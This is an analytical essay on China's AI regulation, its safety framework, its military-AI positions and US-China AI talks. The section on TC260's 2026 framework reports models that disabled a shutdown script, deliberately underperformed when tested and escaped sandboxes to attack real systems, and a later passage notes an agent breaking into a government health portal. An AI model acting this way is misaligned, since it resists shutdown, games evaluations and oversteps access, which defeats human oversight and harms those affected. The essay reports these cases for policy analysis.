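The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC) and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers every general-purpose chatbot. The provider must also keep out content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and take steps against discrimination.

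Companies test their models against a technical standard from 2024. Each company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of off-limits questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all would fail.

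Officials then test the model themselves by asking it questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that some companies needed months to pass. The system can delay a product considerably, but the delay comes after the company has trained the model. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

The Measures exempt anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory may train a model of any size and use it internally, including to design its successor. Amodei fears the stage when AI helps build the next AI before customers have seen either, and China's strictest rules begin only after that stage.

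The rules that affect training are about data. Developers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. Under the 2024 standard, they must also reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. None of these rules caps how capable a model may become. The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter. It would have required providers to make generated content "true and accurate" and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned material. After companies and lawyers objected, the final text required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

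Ethics rules from December 2023 cover slightly more laboratory work. An institution needs approval from its own ethics committee and then from outside experts to develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. The planned use triggers the review, so a powerful general model with no particular planned use might never need one.

Parliament has since added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Wei Ping (2026), in a state-media commentary on that year's cybersecurity week, praises the new Article 20 as the first provision to turn the national AI strategy into law. Article 20 is the highest-ranking Chinese legal text on AI safety, but it is mostly a promise of state support for AI research, training data and computing power, with a shorter passage on ethics and risk monitoring.

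The newest rules deal with AI agents. A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and that users should keep the final decision. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, expects the standard to be the world's first of its kind.

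China also limits access to foreign AI. Under the Interim Measures, the CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. This power has little practical effect for now because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. If either company started to, Chinese users would still need Beijing's permission.

### The safety framework and loss of control

Officials have written most about AI escaping human control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, has issued a new version every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

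The warnings have become more concrete with each version. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. An expert said on the CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

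TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer presents the danger as only a future one. The committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores, which sounds very much like the Hugging Face incident. The committee also writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that this is speeding up progress.

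It attributes the cases to industry reports, and the best-known such reports come from American companies. The government's own standards committee evidently takes talk of runaway AI seriously, though a trade expert in Global Times had dismissed it as an excuse. There is also evidence from a Chinese model. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the sandbox (the sealed test environment) where Britain's AI Security Institute was running it.

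Even so, the committee's principles make innovation the "first task" (第一要务) of AI policy. They also call preventing risk the "starting point and end point", though this phrase carries less weight than it seems to. The principles say regulators should tolerate mistakes in new technology and use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try products under supervision, but should act promptly against risks to human survival. None of the five principles limits how capable a model may become. The committee grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, while American and European lawmakers have often started from the computing power used to train it.

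TC260 also lists American export controls as a safety risk. Under the heading of risks inherent in AI, after faulty chips and flawed software, the committee accuses "individual countries" (个别国家) of using monopoly and export controls to block the supply chain "maliciously". Part of this is reasonable as engineering, since a hospital that relies on a foreign model has a safety problem if the supplier cuts it off overnight, as Anthropic did to its customers in June. Unlike a hallucination, though, a cut-off isn't inherent in the technology, and the hospital has the same problem whether or not anyone acted maliciously. By the committee's reasoning, China's own restrictions on rare earths for chipmaking would also be a safety risk.

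The document uses this broad idea of safety throughout. According to an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the American debate is mostly about how powerful a model is, while the Chinese list also includes ideological security, loss of cultural diversity and an "intelligence gap". An appendix to the document counts respect for sovereignty, and the right not to be forced to take sides, as part of trustworthy AI. Chinese and American officials can therefore mean quite different things when they say they take AI safety very seriously.

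The guidance on agents is the most practical part. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve risky operations, and the operator should revoke an agent's credentials when it stops using the agent. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff. These measures could limit the damage an agent does in use, but they wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a stronger one.

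In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a CAC research institute describes oversight that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, concedes in the same report that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors and weak guardrails still has gaps. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

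Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework, though parts of it may become binding. OhmyNews describes how the framework's contents pass into national standards, then into rules for particular industries, and then into company practice. The agent standard now being drafted would be the first test of whether the passages about loss of control follow the same path. China has no general AI law that could make them binding. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was still speeding up research on broader legislation.

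### Chen Yixin's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his article on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay and the day before TC260 released its framework. It appeared in China Cyberspace, a magazine on internet policy, so Chen almost certainly wrote it before Amodei's essay came out. The article's title calls for a "security barrier" around AI and for AI's "healthy and orderly development".

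Chen begins with the opportunity AI presents. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a "new track" for strategic rivalry between great powers (大国战略博弈的新赛道). Chinese diplomats say AI should not become a field for such rivalry. These statements are compatible, since Chen is describing the world and the diplomats are saying how it should be. But Chen also wants China to "seize the initiative" (抢占先机), which is advice for competing well rather than for ending the competition.

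The financial news site JRJ reprints his six risks at length:

| Risk | What Chen has in mind |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes and AI-written rumours against the Party's rule |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which find software flaws in bulk |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies using AI, and Chinese users typing sensitive data into foreign AI products |
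| Monopoly | Countries that restrict technology in the name of security |
| Social order | Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, and laws that lag behind |
| War | Armies that see, decide and strike better because of AI |

Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that human extinction isn't on the list. Chen worries most about what people might do to China with AI. That is unsurprising for a security minister, and it doesn't show that other parts of the government think the same.

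Fourth, Chen accuses 有关国家, "the countries concerned", of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back "in the name of" protecting national security. He says they do this through blacklists, technology controls, a monopoly on industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. Lianhe Zaobao interprets the phrase as referring to the United States, and no other country fits the description.

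Chen's third risk weakens the complaint that follows it. He blames Chinese users for sending data abroad through foreign AI products, which is a security argument for keeping people away from foreign technology. The American order against DeepSeek, which the commerce ministry condemned, is based on the same argument. Chen could answer that protecting one's own data is different from stopping others from buying chips, but that distinction would also justify the DeepSeek order.

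His article also contains the clearest request for restraint by a Chinese minister that month. He wants China to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI risks, with a supervision platform, early warnings and regular guidance for companies. In discussing social order, he writes that AI's rapid development has broken through the old framework of technology governance and that the law has not kept up. Amodei makes much the same observation but concludes that developers should slow down, while Chen wants regulators to move faster. Chen also asks for more research on chips, basic theory and software, and for more data and computing infrastructure.

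Newspapers emphasized different parts of Chen's article. The Straits Times reported a call for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) cited the article as evidence that Beijing was defending an "all-systems-go pace". Both reports are accurate but incomplete. Chen applies "faster" to both the safeguards and the technology, so quoting only one half can make him look like either a cautious regulator or an advocate of racing ahead.

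### Qiushi and the intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal Qiushi published a much darker warning. According to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

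The Chinese term was 智能爆发. Translators usually render Good's "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. 爆发 describes a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out, so some Chinese readers took the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. That reading is less technical, but it doesn't soften the sentence about human survival.

Four months earlier, in July 2026, Qiushi had published a very different article about AI, Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"). Wen worried that people would surrender their judgement to algorithms and turn into data points. Citing Marx and Zhuangzi, Wen argued that a machine is only an extension of human powers. The remedy was law, ethics review and public education, which should keep up as the technology grows stronger. A tool of this kind may degrade its users but has no goals of its own,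 while the November warning makes sense only if AI can be something other than a tool.

How much the change matters is in dispute. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment scholar who wrote about the 2025 framework, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Both could be right. An article isn't an instruction to officials just because it appears in the Central Committee's journal. But the journal's editors don't print a sentence about the end of humanity by accident, and other officials may now repeat it without much risk. If Xi or the Politburo starts using the phrase, Sheehan's reading will look much stronger.

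The warning also fits a trend that began at a higher level than Qiushi. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 wrote about recursive self-improvement in September. Compared with those texts, the November article stands out more for its bluntness than for new ideas.

By jacquesthibs's account, it did not call for slowing down. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse, saying "this thousand-*li* horse" should run both fast and steadily. A commentary on Qiushi's website (2026) expanded on the line two days later. Its writer argued that "stability without speed is stagnation", while speed without stability is a gamble. He or she wanted clear rules partly because they make companies and users more confident, which helps AI to spread.

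That works for most risks, because a factory or a bank will adopt AI sooner if it trusts the system. It works less well for an intelligence explosion. If AI improves itself faster than officials can write rules, keeping development steady requires either slowing it down or having controls in place before the explosion starts. Qiushi's July commentary on the horse did not address this case, and the November warning makes the omission more noticeable.

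Chinese companies are working towards what Qiushi warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but don't yet believe it will go far beyond them. Some engineers in Chinese laboratories told Mint that an existential threat looked distant because they still trailed the Americans by months or more. People with these views can agree with Qiushi's warning and still continue the work.

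### A narrow definition of unacceptable weapons

China's proposals on weapons are older than its worries about runaway AI. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which made China the first permanent member of the Security Council to support one. It then explained that the ban would cover only the use of these weapons, so countries could still develop and produce them.

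In a position paper that year, and again in a working paper in 2022, China described the weapons it had in mind by five traits. Each one leaves something out:

| Trait | Meaning in the Chinese papers | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive or other means to kill | A drone that only jams or disables equipment |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | A drone that a person supervises after launch |
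| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the mission once it has begun | A drone with a recall button |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, setting and target | A missile that looks only for tanks |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | A weapon whose software stays fixed after launch |

The wording suggests that an unacceptable weapon has all five traits. Most people would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it circled over a battlefield for an hour, picked out a vehicle by itself and destroyed it, even if a distant operator could call it back. Under the 2022 paper, such a drone could well be acceptable, because China accepts a "high degree of autonomy" if humans can suspend the weapon at any time and it complies with the laws of war. Software that recommends targets to a commander falls outside the definition.

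Probably no army would want a weapon with all five traits, because commanders don't like weapons they can't stop and killing indiscriminately is already illegal. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a much wider ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are aimed at people, with strict rules for other autonomous weapons.

China's defenders could reply that it at least supports a binding treaty, which the United States has opposed for years. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon as such. The United States therefore doesn't accept even the narrow ban China supports, which would require China to give up very little. Such a ban might also expand, as some arms treaties have, but only if its members wanted it to.

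China published a position paper on military AI in December 2021. It asked countries, especially large ones, to be cautious, to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. A State Council white paper on arms control repeated the call for caution in November 2025, which gives the position the central government's authority. The Straits Times reports that Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI carefully to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

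### Votes and signatures

When other countries have drafted the text, China has usually stayed out:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
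| "Blueprint for action" from the second summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Declaration of the third summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Seoul blueprint was more specific than the short, general text from The Hague. Its provisions included human control over every action critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. All the summit texts are voluntary, so signing would not have required China to give up any weapons. Chinese diplomats may have objected to the content, or to a process that American allies had organised. China's preference for the UN would explain why it stayed away from the summits, but not why it abstained in the General Assembly.

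American behaviour has become more like China's. By February 2026 neither country would sign at A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

### Humans and the nuclear decision

Two months after declining the Seoul text, China agreed to part of it. On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China had not previously accepted any such limit together with the United States. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China to do the same.

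The understanding consists of matching passages in each side's account of the meeting, with no treaty, inspection or definition of human control. The two leaders also mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while a 2022 American policy document covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. If an AI system analyzing satellite data wrongly reported incoming missiles and left a leader six minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but the false report might cause a nuclear war.

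Neither side gave up anything it wanted. Leaders don't want to hand their most important power to a machine, and China's Communist Party, which insists on its "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, may want to even less. The leaders in Lima spoke about who decides to use a nuclear weapon, and later commentators have sometimes made too much of their agreement. The Standard's editorial *Guardrails for the machine age* cites it and the AI talks in Geneva as signs that both capitals recognise rogue AI, a separate issue, as an existential threat.

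Just over two weeks after Lima, the United States widened its chip controls and Beijing banned mineral exports, but neither government withdrew from the nuclear understanding. In this case, at least, a dispute over access to chips and minerals did not end an agreement on how AI is used, although Chinese officials often say that American restrictions damage the basis for cooperation. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that the two countries agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

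### The defence ministry and China's own programmes

China's defence ministry criticises American military AI more strongly than Chinese diplomats do in Geneva. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Jiang condemned the unrestricted military use of AI and objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He warned that the world of the American film *The Terminator*, in which machines wage war on humanity, could become real.

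Jiang's point about unrestricted use was fair, since the Pentagon did want to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. But the dispute was public because an American company could refuse the military and argue about it in court and in the press. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and argue about it publicly, and foreigners would be unlikely to hear of the refusal. Jiang's criticism also appealed to the fear of machines escaping human control, which a foreign ministry spokesman might have called a threat narrative in another context.

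The PLA is working on the same technology. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, and estimated from them that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of these contracts were for things like autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and logistics.

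At the parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots. In October, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Armies and arms makers exaggerate in parades and brochures, and a prototype may never enter service. But together with the contracts, this evidence shows that China is trying to compete.

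None of this breaks China's stated rules. A drone that somebody can recall and software that advises a commander are both acceptable under the 2022 paper. Chen's sixth risk is similarly ambiguous. He writes that whoever can perceive, judge and strike more precisely through algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and cites the US and Israeli conflict with Iran as an example. He lists this as a danger, but a general could read it as a reason to acquire these capabilities.

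Some Chinese officers have doubts about AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET found many warnings in Chinese defence journals that AI systems are unreliable, vulnerable to deception and liable to escalate a crisis. The Party's wish to control its army also favours human control of these systems. These may be better reasons to expect human control in practice than anything China has signed, because they don't depend on trusting another country's promise.

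The programmes also weaken the Chinese complaint that security is only an excuse for the chip controls. When a Chinese arms maker advertises a vehicle that runs on a Chinese language model, it is harder to argue that civilian AI has nothing to do with the PLA. This gives the worry behind the controls a real basis, but it doesn't show that the controls are wise or that they go no further than security requires.

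### Which limits China accepts, and on whose authority

| Limit | Chinese position | Highest authority behind it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of frontier development | No limit; AI should run "both fast and steady" | Xi | No |
| Public release and permitted content | Accepts, and enforces strictly | CAC and other agencies, under national laws | Yes, companies serving the Chinese public |
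| Human control over AI in general | Accepts as a principle | Xi | Not yet, apart from duties concerning agents |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Accepts a ban on using a very narrow class | Diplomats' position papers | No; no treaty exists |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepts human control | Xi, with Biden | Politically only |
| Access to chips and models | Rejects American limits, applies its own | Xi and the commerce ministry | Yes, China's own export and import rules |

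Xi has personally endorsed the broadest statements in the table, that AI should stay under human control and that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but he has left others to define control. Regulators write the binding rules, which apply mainly to content, data and products. A foreign government trying to judge whether China would accept a limit on the pace of AI development would learn more from changes to the exemption for models that stay inside the laboratory than from another speech about human control. A limit on self-improving AI would have to start with that exemption, and the CAC could narrow it without waiting for an agreement with Washington.

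## Talks with Washington and the use each side makes of the other's refusal

In September 2026 leading American politicians rejected a slowdown because, they said, China would not join one. They began saying so before anyone had asked the Chinese government. On 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", not even the American defence budget (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Apparently on the same occasion, he added, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

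On 13 September, the day before the foreign ministry's first answer, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and thought winning would itself help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

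The prediction that China won't pause is a reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason not to seek a joint pause, which Johnson partly allowed for. On 15 September he rejected a transnational agency for AI but expected Trump and Xi to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also said that AI companies were free to slow down voluntarily. But if slower American progress gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress or the companies choose the pace, so Johnson seems to object to regulation at least as much as to slowing down.

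These speakers were also addressing Americans. Bloomberg thought Bessent's warning was aimed at people who object to data centres near their homes. On 28 September Johnson called that opposition a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation), according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*, which relays Newsweek. In August the social network X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, but only around 200 of them had posted about AI and energy. So few accounts are unlikely to explain why 55% of Americans supported slowing AI development in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll.

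### China as an argument against American rules

American companies were using China in this way long before the slowdown debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming paper by the article's writer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, collects examples:

| When | Who invoked China | What for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | Billions in government funding |
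| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Avoiding restrictions on areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeating SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing |
| 2025 | David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar | Defending Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | Opposing a "patchwork" of state laws |
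| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on Trump's AI plan | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules, among other requests |

Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. He argued that the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have been the reason.

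The campaign against SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". China already had strict rules on releasing chatbots but put few limits on training them. The comparison with China is therefore a better argument against limits on the pace of AI development than against tests before release, though American companies have used it against both.

People draw different policy conclusions from the fear of losing to China. Anthropic concludes that Washington should restrict chip sales. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to build its own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI.

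There is less public evidence of Chinese companies using American progress to argue against Chinese rules, perhaps because they lobby ministries mostly in private. Eric Xu's advice that Chinese laboratories should speed up comes close, as does a speech in Malaysia by Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank. According to NDTV Profit, Gao said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and gave this as the reason it was "so committed to push forward AI leadership". Bessent makes the same argument for the United States. Gao doesn't speak for the government, and officials who say that AI shouldn't be a contest between great powers would have trouble endorsing his speech.

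American talk of a race can also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the effect is plausible, because an official in Beijing who proposes to restrain Chinese laboratories has to explain why China should hold back while Washington says it intends to win.

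### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some members of Congress still want to stop advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

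Congress can bind American companies and foreign ones that do business in the United States, but it can't order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop training a model. Johnson's objection therefore has more force against a national ban than against an agreement with China. If the Act passed and China did nothing, only the leading country would slow down, which is what Americans fear. The Act's supporters would need either a parallel Chinese commitment or a way to put pressure on China. The obvious way is chip controls, but the United States would then be slowing its own companies while restricting China's access to chips, and Chinese officials would have the same grievance they already have against Amodei.

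Earlier in 2026, Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports, and the head of the American Edge Project said that politicians like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The Wall Street Journal was reporting at the time that Bessent might lead official talks with China on AI.

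The Act's prospects improved somewhat when Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, although Trump could veto it. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover the stage of development that China's own rules do not regulate, so a matching Chinese measure would at least be easy to describe.

### Three exchanges in September

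The first exchange began on 8 September, when Bessent gave his warning and three American agencies published their advisory on distillation. In its reply the next evening, the commerce ministry treated the involvement of security agencies as a sign that Washington was protecting its companies' profits. Mao Ning had replied earlier and more mildly for the foreign ministry, without addressing Bessent's words. Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report, sets her reply beside his warning. Bessent had said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and Mao said that both countries were major AI powers and should cooperate more.

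The second followed Amodei's essay. Global Times treated Johnson's refusal of a moratorium and Amodei's request for a slowdown as two forms of containment. China Daily's editorial of 14 September argued that American restrictions were moving from chips to software because the chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. Yet according to The Straits Times, the same editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety.

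The American press treated Chinese complaints about chips as evidence of China's position on an AI slowdown. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, a Washington Post report concluded that Beijing's scepticism and Trump's refusal made a strict international agreement unlikely. In The Insider's summary, State Security Minister Chen Yixin "directly" connects Amodei's initiative with American export controls. The proof given is Chen's complaint about countries that restrict others' access to technology, which mentions neither Amodei nor slowing down.

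The third exchange took place during Xi's state visit to Washington. On 24 September Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports both statements.

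They are consistent, because a government can want human control without wanting a limit on pace, and China's published programme contains no such limit. Trump may also have known what Chinese negotiators told Bessent that week. But his post is an American president's account of the Chinese position, and Xi neither confirmed nor denied it in his public remarks.

Two days later Trump gave a different impression, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes the remark without making clear who "they" are. If Trump meant the Chinese, he had said on Thursday that they wanted to leave AI alone and on Saturday that they wanted to stop American progress. Either claim served as a reason not to slow down. He also put the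 American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". Chinese officials who describe American policy as an attempt to hold on to a monopoly could cite that remark as evidence.

### What the September talks produced

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. According to Radio China's account, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa carried, the delegation discussed technological risks and global governance and objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI.

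China's commerce ministry announced on 28 September that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would run the new AI dialogue as part of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They had already held a first session during talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. This arrangement puts senior leaders from both sides in charge of the dialogue. Because the same officials also negotiate tariffs, it is easier to trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs, and a collapse of the trade truce could end both sets of talks.

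The summit's results on AI were the dialogue itself, another session in November, and a channel for each government to warn the other about serious incidents. Bessent said the United States had proposed the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese State Council to "AI".

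Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it suggests something fake, and his officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI. When Bessent said on 10 November that he had established "a new dialogue with China on SI", he meant talks about AI in general. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) expanded the letters to "superintelligence", which made it sound as if the talks were about the machines that Sanders wants to ban. Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command".

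Washington also claimed more agreement on the change of name than Beijing confirmed. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

A warning channel would not limit AI, and it will be hard to run. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Both must then agree on how severe an incident must be to qualify, and technical staff must handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on events that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack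 that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly and to deny an attack.

The first of Triolo's conditions is an obstacle. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American ally waited three months to find out, a hotline to Beijing would not have helped China much in a similar case, because Washington can only pass on what it knows.

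Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to settle. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session was due on 27 November.

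### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, which did not mention military use but reported that Xi had asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

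| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development, September | Trump: leave it as it is, and China agrees | Xi spoke publicly of human control, not of pace |
| The term "super intelligence", September | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Warning channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| AI in military decisions, November | Bessent: humans always involved | Not mentioned |
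| Human control of AI in general, November | Bessent mentioned only military decisions | Xi called on both countries to ensure it |
| Chips, November | Bessent: restrictions on advanced chips will continue | Not mentioned |

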